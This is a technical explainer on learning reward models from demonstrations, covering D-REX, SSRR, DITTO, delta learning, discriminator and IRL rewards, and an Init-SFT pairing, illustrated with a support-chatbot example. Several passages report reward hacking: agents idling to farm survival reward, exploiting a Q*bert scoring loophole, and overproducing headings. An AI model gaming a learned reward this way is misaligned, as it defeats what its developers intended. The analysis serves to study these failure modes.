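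A short calculation explains why noise should lower quality steadily. Suppose the copy picks the best action with probability $\beta$, and there are so many possible actions that a random one is almost never the best. The copy then makes a mistake with probability

$$p_\epsilon=1-\beta(1-\epsilon)$$

If $\beta=0.6$, the copy makes mistakes 40% of the time without noise, 70% of the time at $\epsilon=0.5$ and all the time at $\epsilon=1$. The calculation assumes that $\beta$ is the same in every state and counts all mistakes equally. Real tasks don't fit these assumptions exactly, but average performance still fell almost steadily as Brown, Goo and Niekum added more noise in two robot tasks and seven Atari games.

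For each Atari game, they trained a policy to imitate ten demonstrations and recorded it playing 20 games at each of five noise levels, from 2% to 100%. They compared D-REX with plain behaviour cloning and with generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), which trains a policy until a discriminator can no longer distinguish its behaviour from the demonstrator's. For the Atari games, they also trained a player with a reward of 1 for every time step it stayed alive.

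| Task | Average demonstration | Best demonstration | D-REX | Behaviour cloning | GAIL | Staying alive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 1,029 | 1,168 | 2,072 | 944 | 2,700 | – |
| HalfCheetah | 188 | 188 | 973 | −116 | 85 | – |
| Beam Rider | 1,524 | 2,216 | 7,220 | 1,269 | 1,778 | 5,584 |
| Breakout | 34.5 | 59 | 94.7 | 29.8 | 0.3 | 68.9 |
| Enduro | 85.5 | 134 | 248 | 83.4 | 62.4 | 0 |
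| Pong | 3.7 | 14 | −9.5 | 8.6 | −3.4 | −5.3 |
| Q*bert | 770 | 850 | 22,544 | 1,014 | 738 | 17,074 |
| Seaquest | 524 | 720 | 801 | 530 | 554 | 1 |
| Space Invaders | 539 | 930 | 1,123 | 426 | 365 | 624 |

D-REX beat the best demonstration in eight of the nine tasks, though these results are again the best of three runs. In Beam Rider, Breakout and Q*bert, a player rewarded only for staying alive also beat the best demonstration (last column), so beating it in those games required no knowledge of the demonstrator's goal. In Q*bert, D-REX also exploited a known loophole that gives almost unlimited points. The wins in Enduro and Seaquest are more convincing, because a player can stay alive in both games by doing nothing, which scores almost no points.

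Brown, Goo and Niekum also tested the learned reward directly, on play better than any in D-REX's training data. They trained the demonstrator program for longer, recorded the stronger versions, and compared the learned reward's totals for these recordings with the true scores. The totals followed the true scores fairly closely in most tasks.

In some early runs of D-REX, the learned reward gave a few points for every moment survived, so the trained player stayed on the start screen and collected them. The random button presses used to make worse demonstrations had never produced an idle player. Brown, Goo and Niekum fixed this by adding four recordings of a player doing nothing and ranking them last.

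### How much worse does noise make a demonstration?

D-REX uses the order of the noise levels and ignores their size. Chen, Paleja and Gombolay (2020), in *Learning from Suboptimal Demonstration via Self-Supervised Reward Regression*, show what this does with three recordings. Hold the total rewards of the least and most noisy recordings, $r_1$ and $r_3$, fixed. Then the D-REX loss is lowest when the middle one is exactly halfway between them:

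$$r_2=\frac{r_1+r_3}{2}$$

This is true whether the middle recording has 50% noise or 1%. But a player who presses a random button 1% of the time is nearly as good as one who never does.

Chen and colleagues measured how performance actually falls with noise in ten games and robot tasks. An S-shaped curve fitted the results almost perfectly, with an average $R^2$ of 0.996, compared with 0.812 for the relationship that D-REX assumes. The curve's position and steepness varied from task to task, so their method, self-supervised reward regression (SSRR), estimates it each time. It first learns a rough reward and a policy from the demonstrations with an existing adversarial method. It then adds noise to the policy, scores the noisy recordings with the rough reward, and fits an S-shaped curve $\sigma(\eta)$ to the scores, where $\eta$ is the noise level. Finally, it trains a new reward so that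 each recording's total matches the curve:

$$\mathcal L(\theta)=\mathbb E_{\tau}\Big[\Big(\sum_t R_\theta(s_t,a_t)-\sigma(\eta_\tau)\Big)^2\Big]$$

SSRR's rewards had correlations of 0.94, 0.94 and 0.97 with the true reward on HalfCheetah, Hopper and Ant, compared with 0.85, −0.02 and 0.62 for the original D-REX. SSRR's recordings were better because Chen and colleagues had also exposed their rough reward and policy to noise during training. When D-REX used the same recordings, its correlation on Hopper rose to 0.88, so most of the gap there came from the recordings and not from the curve. Better recordings alone did not close the gap on the other two tasks, where D-REX's correlation rose only to 0.86 on HalfCheetah and fell to 0.20 on Ant. Policies trained on SSRR's rewards scored 2.6 to 3.4 times as much as the average demonstration, and those trained on D-REX's scored 1.4 to 1.9 times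 as much. For both methods, Chen and colleagues used the reward that correlated best with the true one out of five attempts.

The curve describes average damage, but individual errors vary widely in how much harm they do. *Towards Sample-efficient Apprenticeship Learning from Suboptimal Demonstration* (Chen, Paleja and Gombolay, 2021) points out that the harm depends on whether the noise affects a vital state, and that noise produces only some kinds of bad behaviour. Both problems are worse in text. A random word in a greeting looks odd but does no harm, while deleting "not" from "do not reset the router" reverses the advice.

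### Ranking a language model's own checkpoints

Random tokens quickly turn a support answer into gibberish. A reward model could tell gibberish from the agent's answers by checking only fluency, which would do little to improve $\pi_0$ because it already writes fluently. The degraded answers need to be worse but still plausible, and saved copies of a model from different stages of training (checkpoints) can produce such answers.

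*Aligning Language Models with Demonstrated Feedback* (Shaikh, Lam and colleagues, 2024) presents DITTO, a method designed for fewer than ten demonstrations that ranks responses by the checkpoint that wrote them. DITTO starts with a short round of SFT. In each round after that, the current model writes several responses to each demonstration's prompt, and training on comparisons produces a new checkpoint. DITTO assumes that the demonstrations are better than anything the model writes and that later checkpoints are better than earlier ones, so the SFT policy's responses rank lowest.

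DITTO uses DPO to train the language model on comparisons, so it never fits a separate reward model. In each batch, 70% of the comparisons rank a demonstration above a response from the newest checkpoint, 20% rank a demonstration above a response from an earlier checkpoint, and 10% rank a newer checkpoint's response above an older one's.

Shaikh and colleagues tested DITTO on Mistral 7B, a small open model, with seven texts from each of 20 authors. GPT-4 judged which of two outputs sounded more like the author. On average, DITTO won 72% of its comparisons with other methods on emails and blog posts and 83% on news articles, while SFT won 57% and 74%. In a user study, 16 people each supplied four example emails and judged outputs without knowing which method had produced them. DITTO won 69% of its comparisons and SFT won 56%.

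These results show that DITTO imitates an author better than SFT does when examples are scarce. They don't show that it writes better than the author, because neither test compared the two for quality. Shaikh and colleagues do give a condition for surpassing the demonstrator. If $\mathcal J(\pi)$ is the reward minus the KL penalty, as in the standard objective, the trained policy $\hat\pi$ beats the demonstrations when

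$$\mathcal J(\pi^*)-\mathbb E_{\pi_D}[r]>\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\hat\pi\|\pi^*)-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\hat\pi\|\pi_{ref})$$

But for any policy, $\mathcal J(\pi^*)-\mathcal J(\hat\pi)$ equals $\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\hat\pi\|\pi^*)$. Substituting this into the condition gives $\mathbb E_{\hat\pi}[r]>\mathbb E_{\pi_D}[r]$, which is the same as the conclusion that the policy beats the demonstrations. The derivation of DITTO also defines the demonstrator as the policy with the highest expected reward, so no policy can surpass it.

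Ranking the checkpoints mattered less than having recent responses to compare. In one set of tests, DITTO's win rate was 70.1%. It was 68.1% when the model was trained without comparisons between checkpoints, 63.6% without comparisons between demonstrations and older responses, and 57.3% when Shaikh and colleagues drew all the model's responses at the start instead of refreshing them. The assumption that each checkpoint improves on the last was only roughly true. Performance dipped in the second round, and training for more than six rounds made the model worse, which they attribute to overfitting.

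### Ranking responses by the size of the model

Model size is another easy way to rank responses, because a larger model usually writes better ones than a smaller model from the same family. *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (Geng, Ivison et al., 2025) tests whether such comparisons can improve a model that is already at least as good as both models being compared.

Geng and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter model with DPO to prefer responses from Qwen 2.5 3B to those from Qwen 2.5 1.5B. They used no model larger than 3 billion parameters to write or judge responses. Across eleven benchmarks, the trained model matched Tülu 3, an open model with the same starting point. Tülu 3's developers had used responses from much larger models and had GPT-4o score them, at a cost of about $10,000.

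A smaller experiment isolates the effect of the ranking. Geng and colleagues had Llama 3.1 8B and a 3B Llama model answer the same 50,000 prompts, then trained the 8B model to prefer its own answers over the 3B model's. Its average benchmark score rose from 63.9 to 64.3. Reversing the preferences lowered it to 63.2, and SFT on its own answers lowered it to 62.7. The gain is small, but it did not come from imitating better answers, since the preferred answers were the model's own.

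This comes closer to reward extrapolation than DITTO does, since the model improves beyond the better half of its training data. It differs somewhat from the company's problem because Geng and colleagues started with a model at least as good as whatever wrote the chosen responses, while the company's chatbot may start well below the agent. In their analysis, the chosen response could be weak as long as it wasn't much worse than what the model already wrote. Above that level, the gap in quality between the two responses mattered most.

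One of their experiments measured a response's quality by its number of bold headings. Llama 3.2 3B produced 5.9 headings on average. SFT on responses with three headings reduced this to 4.4. Training the model to prefer responses with three headings to responses with two raised it to 81.1, and the model turned nearly every word into a heading. Extrapolation worked as intended, but the comparisons only showed that three headings were better than two and gave no indication of where to stop.

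### Why worse text may not point towards better text

Every method in this section assumes that the features that distinguish good behavior from bad also distinguish better behavior from good. This assumption is nearly true by definition for a robot that has to move fast, but it can fail for a support answer even when the ranking is entirely correct.

Suppose 80% of the agent's replies about routers include the right step and 10% include a dead link. The company clones the agent and, following D-REX, replaces each sentence with a random one half the time, so 40% of replies now include the right step and 5% the dead link. The clean replies are better on the whole, so the ranking is right. But if the step and the link occur independently, the pairwise loss is lowest when the reward gives about 1.8 points for the right step and 0.7 for the dead link. (These are the logarithms of the odds ratios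 between clean and noisy replies, 6 for the step and 2.1 for the link.) Because the noise removed the agent's bad habits along with its skill, the reward favours both, and optimising it pushes both the right step and the dead link towards appearing in every reply.

Targeted corruption avoids this mistake. Geng and colleagues suggest corrupting existing data in specific ways as a future source of comparisons. The company could replace working links with dead ones in otherwise good answers, and a reward model trained on these pairs would learn to penalise dead links. But someone has to think of each fault first, and the reward model can't learn from these pairs to penalise a fault that both versions share. If the agent always misunderstands a certain billing rule, both versions will contain that misunderstanding. Some kinds of corruption also stop being useful quickly. Adding typing errors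 to answers teaches a model to avoid them, but once it makes none, that part of the reward can't improve it further.

Making the bad examples worse does not necessarily help either. Developers often pair the highest-scored of several responses with the lowest, as Swamy and colleagues did. *Finding the Sweet Spot* (2025) reports that this can work well with five samples per prompt, but that drawing more does not improve the trained model. This may be because the worst of many responses tends to be obviously bad, so rejecting it teaches little about what separates a good response from a better one. But pairs that are too close in quality are often mislabeled. In their robot experiments, Brown, Goo and Niekum discarded pairs whose noise levels differed by less than 0.3, because keeping them made the reward unstable.

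## Ways to fit a reward model to demonstrations

The broadband company can get worse answers from its initial policy, $\pi_0$, instead of damaging the agent's. If $\pi_0$ answers the same ten thousand questions, most of its answers will be worse than the agent's. The company can then train a classifier to tell the two sets apart and use the classifier's score for each answer as a reward.

### From a classifier to a reward

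The reverse KL from the current policy $\pi$ to the demonstrator is

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi\|\pi_D)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[\log\pi(y|x)-\log\pi_D(y|x)\big]$$

Minimising the reverse KL divergence $\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_D)$ between the model $\pi$ and the demonstrator $\pi_D$ is the same as maximising the average of $\log\pi_D(y|x)-\log\pi(y|x)$ over the model's own answers. This looks like a reinforcement learning objective with the log-ratio as the reward. $\pi_D(y|x)$ is unknown for a human demonstrator, so *InverseRLignment* (Sun and van der Schaar) follows earlier adversarial methods and estimates the ratio with a discriminator.

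The discriminator $D(x,y)$ outputs the probability that an answer came from the agent. Given equal numbers of answers from the agent and the model, training maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_D}[\log D(x,y)]+\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[\log(1-D(x,y))]$$

Take one possible answer, which the agent gives with probability $p_D$ and the model with probability $p_\pi$. It contributes $p_D\log D+p_\pi\log(1-D)$ to the total. Setting the derivative to zero gives the best value of $D$ for that answer:

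$$\frac{p_D}{D}-\frac{p_\pi}{1-D}=0\quad\Rightarrow\quad D^*=\frac{p_D}{p_D+p_\pi}$$

Since $1-D^*=p_\pi/(p_D+p_\pi)$, the denominators cancel when we divide one by the other:

$$\log D^*-\log(1-D^*)=\log\frac{p_D}{p_\pi}$$

So an ideal classifier gives the log-ratio from samples alone. A neural classifier normally computes a number $z$, called the logit, and converts it to a probability with $D=\sigma(z)$. Solving for $z$ gives $\log D-\log(1-D)$, so the reward is the logit.

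The numbers of agent and model answers don't have to be equal. With four model answers for each agent answer, every logit falls by $\log 4$, which doesn't change how answers compare. Minimising the Bradley–Terry loss gives the same log-ratio reward, up to a constant for each question, if every pair contains one agent answer and one model answer and the label always favours the agent's.

Suppose a router question has four possible answers:

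| Answer | Agent | Model | $D^*$ | Reward (logit) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete steps, working link | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.75 | 1.10 |
| Generic advice | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.29 | −0.92 |
| Complete steps, dead link | 0.15 | 0.05 | 0.75 | 1.10 |
| Irrelevant answer | 0.05 | 0.25 | 0.17 | −1.61 |

The model's answers have an average reward of −0.59, the negative of the reverse KL, and the agent's average 0.56. A policy that always sent the complete steps with a working link would average 1.10, which is higher than the demonstrator's average. But a policy that always sent the dead link would also average 1.10, because the reward measures only how much more likely the agent is than the model to give an answer, and the agent is three times as likely to give either one.

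If the agent signs every answer "Sam" and the model never does, the ideal $D$ is 1 for every agent answer and 0 for every model answer, so the logits are plus and minus infinity. A real network's logits would be large but finite, and they may reflect little more than the signature. The ideal classifier gives all the model's own answers the same score, so best-of-N can't use it to choose among them. A network can also separate the agent's answers from the model's by memorising its training examples, since two sets of ten thousand long answers are unlikely to share a single text. Accuracy on held-out answers is therefore a better guide than training accuracy to how separable the two sources are. In the router example, even an ideal classifier would be right only 75% of the time.

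If the policy's outputs and the demonstrations have the same distribution, the classifier $D$ outputs one half everywhere, so every logit is zero and the reward is constant. Adversarial training moves towards this point because it retrains the classifier as the policy gets closer to the demonstrator. Sun and van der Schaar fit the classifier once and keep it fixed, partly because adversarial training is unstable and takes a lot of compute. A fixed reward doesn't become constant when the policy matches the demonstrator, so optimisation can continue past that point.

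### What the alternatives need and produce

Training a discriminator is one of several ways to fit a reward model. These methods differ in the data they need and in whether they also produce a policy.

| Method | Takes in | Optimises | Returns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discriminator | Demonstrations and model answers | Telling the two apart | A score for each answer |
| Maximum-likelihood IRL | Demonstrations and model answers | Probability of the demonstrations under the policy that the reward implies | A reward and a policy |
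| Max-margin IRL | Demonstrations and worse answers | The gap between their scores | A score for each answer |
| Inverse soft-Q learning | Demonstrations | The SFT objective plus a link between successive tokens | A policy and a reward for each token |
| Variational Bayesian IRL | Demonstrations (a variant uses comparisons) | The SFT objective plus agreement with a distribution of rewards | A policy, and a mean and spread for each token's reward |
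| Policy log-ratio | The models before and after SFT | Nothing further | A reward for each token |

### Maximum-likelihood IRL

Suppose the company assumes that the agent behaves like the solution to the KL-penalised objective for some unknown reward. Each candidate reward $r$ then predicts how often the agent gives each answer, $\pi_r\propto\pi_{ref}\exp(r/\beta)$. Maximum-likelihood IRL picks the reward whose prediction gives the agent's actual answers the highest probability. Li, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Getting More Juice Out of the SFT Data*, apply this to language models. For a reward with parameters $\theta$, the gradient is

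$$\nabla_\theta\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_D}[\log\pi_r(y|x)]=\frac{1}{\beta}\Big(\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_D}[\nabla_\theta r]-\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_r}[\nabla_\theta r]\Big)$$

The second term comes from the normalising constant $Z(x)$, so each step raises the reward of the agent's answers and lowers the reward of answers from the policy that the current reward implies. If the reward could be any function and the company had unlimited demonstrations, training would end at $r=\beta\log(\pi_D/\pi_{ref})$ plus a constant. This is the discriminator's reward multiplied by $\beta$, with the reference model as the other source of answers.

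Maximum-likelihood IRL behaves differently from SFT when the reward is limited. Li and colleagues give an example with three possible answers, all equally likely under $\pi_{ref}$, and a single demonstration of the third. SFT moves all the probability to the third answer. If rewards must lie between 0 and 1 and $\beta$ is 0.5, maximum-likelihood IRL gives the third answer 79% and the others about 11% each. Limiting the reward therefore helps preserve what the model learned before fine-tuning, including its bad answers.

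In principle the algorithm alternates between updating the reward and the policy, but in their experiments with a 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia model, Li and colleagues fitted the reward once on all the demonstrations and then trained the policy once. A separate 7-billion-parameter reward model scored the resulting policy higher than SFT, though they had also used that model to select the 10,000 demonstrations. A more informative test used rejected answers that none of the methods had seen in training. SFT gave these answers more probability than the preferred ones, while the IRL methods favoured the preferred answers.

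One version saves compute by using the log-ratio between the policy and the reference model as the reward, instead of training a separate reward model. The best of four settings raised a 7-billion-parameter model's average over six benchmarks from 59.48 to 61.03, while the worst raised it to only 59.85. Self-play fine-tuning, a special case of the method, reached 61.02, so the gain is little evidence for preferring the more general version.

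### Max-margin IRL

Max-margin IRL fits a reward that scores the demonstrations as far above other answers as possible. In *Insights from the Inverse*, Joselowitz, Majumdar and colleagues (2024) tested whether this method could recover a known reward. They trained Pythia models with 70 million and 410 million parameters to avoid toxic language, using a toxicity classifier as the reward, and treated the trained models' outputs as demonstrations.

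The recovered reward is a linear function of the original model's internal activations. Each training pair contains a non-toxic output from the trained model and a toxic one from the original model. If $x$ is the non-toxic output's score minus the toxic output's score, the loss is $-x$ when $x$ is positive and $-2x$ when it is negative, so pairs in the wrong order count double. Increasing $x$ always lowers the loss, so the algorithm has to cap the size of the linear function's weights. The scores rank answers, but unlike a discriminator's logits, they don't estimate how much more likely an answer is under one source than under the other.

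In their abstract, Joselowitz and colleagues report up to 85% accuracy at predicting human preferences. Their detailed results, for classifying text as toxic or not, are 84.2% for the smaller model and 88.5% for the larger. The recovered reward slightly outperformed the original on this test, so it can't be an exact copy. They also report non-identifiability, the same ambiguity that Ng and Russell described, so a reward can predict people's judgements well without being the one that produced the behaviour. The test is also easier than the company's problem, because recognising toxic text is easier than telling which of two support answers is slightly worse.

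In a smaller experiment with made-up sentences, the worse answers were toxic examples. Without them in training, 64% of the sentences that the reward classified as non-toxic were actually non-toxic. Adding them raised this to 74%.

### Rewards for individual tokens

A score for a whole answer doesn't show which sentence earned it. Inverse soft-Q learning gives a reward to each token by reinterpreting the numbers that a language model already computes. Before choosing a token, the model gives every candidate $a$ a logit, which the method treats as $Q(s,a)$, the reward for adding $a$ to the text $s$ plus the value of the text that results. Let $V(s)=\log\sum_a\exp Q(s,a)$ be the value of a text, and let $s'$ be the text after adding $a$. Then

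$$\log\pi(a|s)=Q(s,a)-V(s),\qquad r(s,a)=Q(s,a)-V(s')$$

SFT determines the token probabilities but not the rewards. Adding 3 to every logit at one position leaves the probabilities unchanged, but it raises the reward for the token at that position by 3 and lowers the reward for the token before it by 3. *Imitating Language via Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Wulfmeier, Bloesch and colleagues, 2024) shows that inverse soft-Q learning amounts to the SFT objective plus a temporal-difference term, which ties each token's $Q$ to the value of the text that follows.

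The company could use this method on its fixed set of agent answers without sampling from the model. Wulfmeier and colleagues report that the method, though more complex than SFT, can lead to better task performance and more varied responses. In their review of this work, Zeng and colleagues also highlight the preserved diversity and call the method a strong alternative to SFT even without newly generated data.

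*Approximated Variational Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Model Alignment* (Cai, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) estimates a range of plausible rewards for each token, using a network that outputs a mean and a standard deviation. Training makes the demonstrated tokens likely, as SFT does, while keeping each reward distribution close to a standard normal distribution. It also makes $Q$ at one token, minus the discounted $Q$ at the next, likely under the reward distribution, which keeps the policy and the reward consistent with each other.

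The reward model trained only on preferred answers scored the preferred answer in a pair above the rejected one 59% to 71% of the time. It beat an ordinary Bradley–Terry model, which had seen both answers, in five of six tests. That would be a remarkable result for a company that has only good answers. However, a variant that also learned from comparisons has the same accuracy as the preferred-only model, to two decimal places, in five of the six tests. Two different training objectives should rarely agree so closely, so the result needs an independent check.

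Cai and colleagues also trained Llama 2 7B directly on demonstrations. The resulting model beat SFT by 58% to 35% on general instructions, with the rest ties, but only by 47% to 43% on mathematics. When they use a learned reward for reinforcement learning, they maximise its mean and ignore its spread. The main attraction of a Bayesian method here is that the spread could be used to steer the policy away from answers whose reward is very uncertain.

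### A reward that needs no extra training

The company can get a reward without fitting anything beyond the SFT policy. The discriminator estimates $\log(\pi_D/\pi_0)$ when the other source is the initial policy. SFT has already produced an approximation to $\pi_D$ whose probabilities the company can compute, so it can substitute that:

$$r(x,y)=\log\pi_{SFT}(y|x)-\log\pi_0(y|x)=\sum_t\log\frac{\pi_{SFT}(y_t|x,y_{<t})}{\pi_0(y_t|x,y_{<t})}$$

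If the SFT policy gives three successive tokens probabilities of 0.5, 0.8 and 0.9, and the initial policy gives them 0.1, 0.4 and 0.9, their log-ratio rewards are 1.61, 0.69 and 0. The total is 2.30, the natural log of 10, because the SFT policy is ten times as likely as the initial policy to write the phrase. With $\pi_0$ as the reference model and $\beta=1$, the policy that maximises this reward minus the KL penalty is $\pi_{SFT}$. Lowering $\beta$ pushes the policy further in the direction that SFT moved it.

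An ideal classifier trained to distinguish samples from $\pi_{SFT}$ and $\pi_0$ would learn the same function, their log-ratio. Training one is worthwhile only if it generalises differently from the exact log-ratio, for instance by learning a simpler rule, as Swamy and colleagues' argument suggests. The exact log-ratio reflects every change that SFT made, including a greater tendency to send dead links.

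Li, Vu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Imitation*, reach a similar reward through inverse soft-Q learning. Without the extra regularisation, its objective for one demonstration collapses into the SFT objective:

$$\sum_t\big[Q(s_t,a_t)-V(s_{t+1})\big]-V(s_0)=\sum_t\big[Q(s_t,a_t)-V(s_t)\big]=\sum_t\log\pi(a_t|s_t)$$

The values cancel because each one appears at two neighbouring positions and the value after the final token is zero. So an SFT policy already contains a reward for each token. $\log\pi_{SFT}$ alone would favour short answers, because every extra token adds a negative number. If each token has a probability of 0.5, the log-probabilities sum to −7 for ten tokens and −69 for a hundred. Subtracting the log-probability under an earlier model removes most of this length penalty.

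The earlier model in *Beyond Imitation* is a checkpoint saved halfway through SFT. The experiments used 100,000 demonstrations and four pretrained models with 4 to 8 billion parameters. After SFT, the models were trained with reinforcement learning on the same prompts, using the token rewards. The resulting models beat their SFT versions in 55% to 67% of comparisons on three benchmarks, with GPT-4o as the judge. Without the halfway checkpoint, the win rate against SFT was about 50% or lower.

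Earlier SFT checkpoints, which are closer to $\pi_0$, gave worse results than the halfway one. *Beyond Imitation* attributes this to larger and noisier rewards. A late checkpoint also did worse, because it differs too little from the final model to provide much signal. The plain difference between $\pi_{SFT}$ and $\pi_0$ may therefore be a poor reward for reinforcement learning, even though it is the obvious choice in theory.

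Rewarding each token helped too. When the model received the same total reward only at the end of an answer, it won less often on every benchmark, and the Mistral model did worse than SFT. In a single example that the researchers constructed, they changed a multiplier in an arithmetic problem from 1.2 to 2.2, and the reward dropped at the changed digit.

All these comparisons are with the SFT policy, so they don't show that any model surpassed its demonstrator. The paper does prove that the true reward rises if the learned reward rises enough, but the required rise is large. If the learned reward is wrong by up to 0.01 per token and answers can run to 200 tokens, the total learned reward has to rise by more than 4 before the guarantee applies.

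### Learning from expert reasoning

Token-level rewards are especially useful for models that write out their reasoning before answering, because one wrong step can spoil a long solution. *Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) adapts adversarial IRL to this setting. A critic trained on expert solutions and the model's own attempts assigns a reward to the whole solution, each stretch of it, or each token. The same reward is used to train the model, choose among finished solutions, and locate mistakes. The method doesn't require labels for individual steps or a program that checks the final answer.

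The broadband company could try this if the agent had kept notes on how they diagnosed each fault. But the critic, like any other discriminator, can rely on superficial differences. If the agent's notes are full of abbreviations that the model never uses, the critic can distinguish them from the model's by the abbreviations alone, without evaluating the diagnosis.

*Native Reasoning Models* (2026) avoids a critic by using only the expert's final answer. The model writes its own reasoning, and the reward depends on how much probability it then gives to each token of the expert's answer. Suppose one line of reasoning gives three tokens probabilities of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1, and another gives all three 0.6. The arithmetic mean is higher for the first (0.63 to 0.60), but the geometric mean is higher for the second (0.60 to 0.43) because a single low probability lowers it more. The method can teach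 reasoning that no demonstration contained, but its target is still the expert's answer. If that answer contains a dead link, reasoning that leads the model to a working one gets a lower reward.

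## Choosing the comparison samples: a reward model tailored to the language model

A discriminator that compares the agent's answers with those of the initial model $\pi_0$ is trained only to identify which of them wrote each answer, though ideally it would learn what makes the agent's answers better. If the agent writes "pop the router back on" where $\pi_0$ writes "restart the device", the discriminator can succeed by recognising the agent's phrasing, without assessing whether the advice would fix the fault. A chatbot optimised against it would then be rewarded for sounding like the agent.

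Sun and van der Schaar call this problem source heterogeneity, meaning differences between two authors' responses that reveal who wrote them but are unrelated to quality. Their examples are particular verbs and response formats. These differences are hard to avoid because the demonstrator is usually a person or a stronger language model, and neither writes quite like the model the company wants to train.

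The method keeps the demonstrations out of the reward model's training data. Fine-tuning on the demonstrations produces the SFT policy, and the reward model is trained to distinguish that policy's answers from the initial policy's. Both sets of answers come from nearly the same network, so they share most of its quirks and differ mainly in what SFT changed.

### Three pairings

With a set of demonstrations and a language model, the company has three sources of answers and three ways to pair them:

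| Pairing | Labelled better | Labelled worse | Heterogeneity, as Sun and van der Schaar rate it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Init-Demo | Demonstrations | Answers from $\pi_0$ | High |
| SFT-Demo | Demonstrations | Answers from $\pi_{SFT}$ | Higher |
| Init-SFT | Answers from $\pi_{SFT}$ | Answers from $\pi_0$ | Low |

SFT narrows the gap in quality between the model's answers and the demonstrations more than it narrows the gap in style, so style makes up more of the remaining difference. This weakens the case for SFT-Demo, which is that the SFT policy already writes decent answers, so the classifier would have to find subtler faults.

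Suppose the agent often uses regional phrases, which SFT hardly teaches the model, and signs every answer "Sam", which SFT teaches it easily. The table gives made-up frequencies for these two habits and for including the right step. If the three occur independently, the last three columns show how many points an ideal classifier awards for each. (Each is the logarithm of the ratio between the feature's odds in the two sources.)

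| Feature | $\pi_0$ | $\pi_{SFT}$ | Agent | Init-Demo reward | SFT-Demo reward | Init-SFT reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right step | 30% | 60% | 80% | 2.2 | 1.0 | 1.3 |
| Regional phrase | 1% | 2% | 60% | 5.0 | 4.3 | 0.7 |
| "Sam" signature | 1% | 95% | 95% | 7.5 | 0 | 7.5 |

Init-Demo gives a regional phrase more than twice as many points as the right step, and SFT-Demo gives it more than four times as many. Only Init-SFT gives the right step more points than a regional phrase.

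Suppose the company samples $N$ answers from $\pi_{SFT}$ and keeps the one with the highest reward. We can ignore the signature because nearly every candidate has it. With the Init-Demo reward, the chosen answer includes the right step 95% of the time for $N=5$ but 82% of the time for $N=50$. Among 50 candidates, there is a 64% chance that at least one contains a regional phrase, and an answer with the phrase gets a higher reward than every answer without it, even if its advice is wrong. With the Init-SFT reward, the chosen answer includes the right step 99% of the time for $N=5$ and practically always for $N=50$.

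The signature earns as many points under Init-SFT as under Init-Demo, because SFT copied it perfectly. This does little harm in best-of-N, since a habit that almost all the candidates share has little effect on which one is chosen. It would be worse if an agent quoted readings from a line-testing tool that the chatbot can't use. SFT might then teach the chatbot to make up readings, and the Init-SFT reward would favour answers that include them.

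Sun and van der Schaar also point out that, in use, the reward model has to rank answers from $\pi_{SFT}$. The training data for an Init-Demo classifier include no such answers, and those for an SFT-Demo classifier include them only as negative examples. An Init-SFT classifier is trained on them as positive examples, but they all have the same label, so the data provide no direct evidence that one is better than another. The classifier can only give higher scores to the answers that look least like the initial policy's.

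### From demonstrations to a chosen answer

For the broadband company, the whole procedure would go like this:

1. Fine-tune $\pi_0$ on the agent's ten thousand answers to get $\pi_{SFT}$.
2. Have $\pi_0$ and $\pi_{SFT}$ each answer the same ten thousand questions.
3. Train a classifier to tell the two sets of new answers apart, and use its logit as the reward.
4. For each new customer question, sample $N$ answers from $\pi_{SFT}$ and send the one with the highest reward. (The published algorithm also allows reinforcement learning at this step.)

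Only step 1 uses the agent's answers, so in steps 2 and 3 the company could also include questions that the agent never answered. These two steps require compute but no human judgement.

The reward comes from the reverse KL divergence, but using a different divergence might not change which answer best-of-N selects. Sun and van der Schaar show that the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which GAIL minimises, leads to a reward of $\log(1+e^z)$, while the reverse KL leads to the logit $z$. Since $\log(1+e^z)$ increases with $z$, both rewards rank the candidates in the same order and select the same answer.

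### The experiment

Sun and van der Schaar took their prompts from HH-RLHF, a public dataset from Anthropic in which annotators compared pairs of replies to the same conversation. They used its Harmless part, where replies should avoid causing harm, and its Helpful part, where replies should be as useful as possible. They asked OpenAI's GPT-4 to complete each conversation and used its replies as the demonstrations.

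GPT-4's content filter blocked many of the Harmless prompts, so 42,500 training prompts produced only 25,600 demonstrations. For Helpful, 43,800 prompts produced 42,700. Each task had another 2,300 prompts for testing.

The models were small even for 2024. The researchers used GPT-2, released in 2019, for Harmless. For Helpful, they used Google's 2-billion-parameter Gemma, the largest model their two graphics cards could handle. They kept the training settings the same for every method within a task.

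They measured quality in two ways. First, they scored responses with a gold reward model, a separate reward model that stands in for true quality. They chose public models that had done well on a reward model benchmark, one built on GPT-2 Large for Harmless and one on Gemma 2B for Helpful. They limited responses to the average length of the demonstrations, 48 tokens for Harmless and 128 for Helpful, so that long answers wouldn't gain an advantage. Second, they used GPT-4 to compare pairs of responses and pick the better one.

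### How the pairings performed

The table shows the average gold score on Harmless when each reward model picked the best of $N$ answers from the SFT policy. The last column shows how often the gold reward model scored the chosen answer above a single answer generated without random sampling. For comparison, the demonstrations scored 1.704 and the SFT policy scored 1.785 without selection.

| Reward used for selection | N = 2 | N = 5 | N = 10 | N = 30 | N = 50 | Win rate, N = 50 |
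|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Init-SFT | 1.901 | 2.063 | 2.171 | 2.272 | 2.333 | 80.5% |
| Init-Demo | 1.691 | 1.575 | 1.506 | 1.362 | 1.330 | 19.3% |
| SFT-Demo | 1.664 | 1.537 | 1.420 | 1.330 | 1.306 | 16.7% |
| Human comparisons | 1.856 | 1.949 | 2.020 | 2.059 | 2.058 | 73.5% |
| Exact log-ratio | 1.926 | 2.191 | 2.282 | 2.348 | 2.383 | 83.5% |

Init-SFT clearly beats the other two pairings. Picking at random would keep the score near 1.785 however many answers the model wrote. Init-Demo and SFT-Demo do worse than that, and their scores fall further as $N$ grows, so the features these rewards scored highly must have been more common in GPT-2's worse answers.

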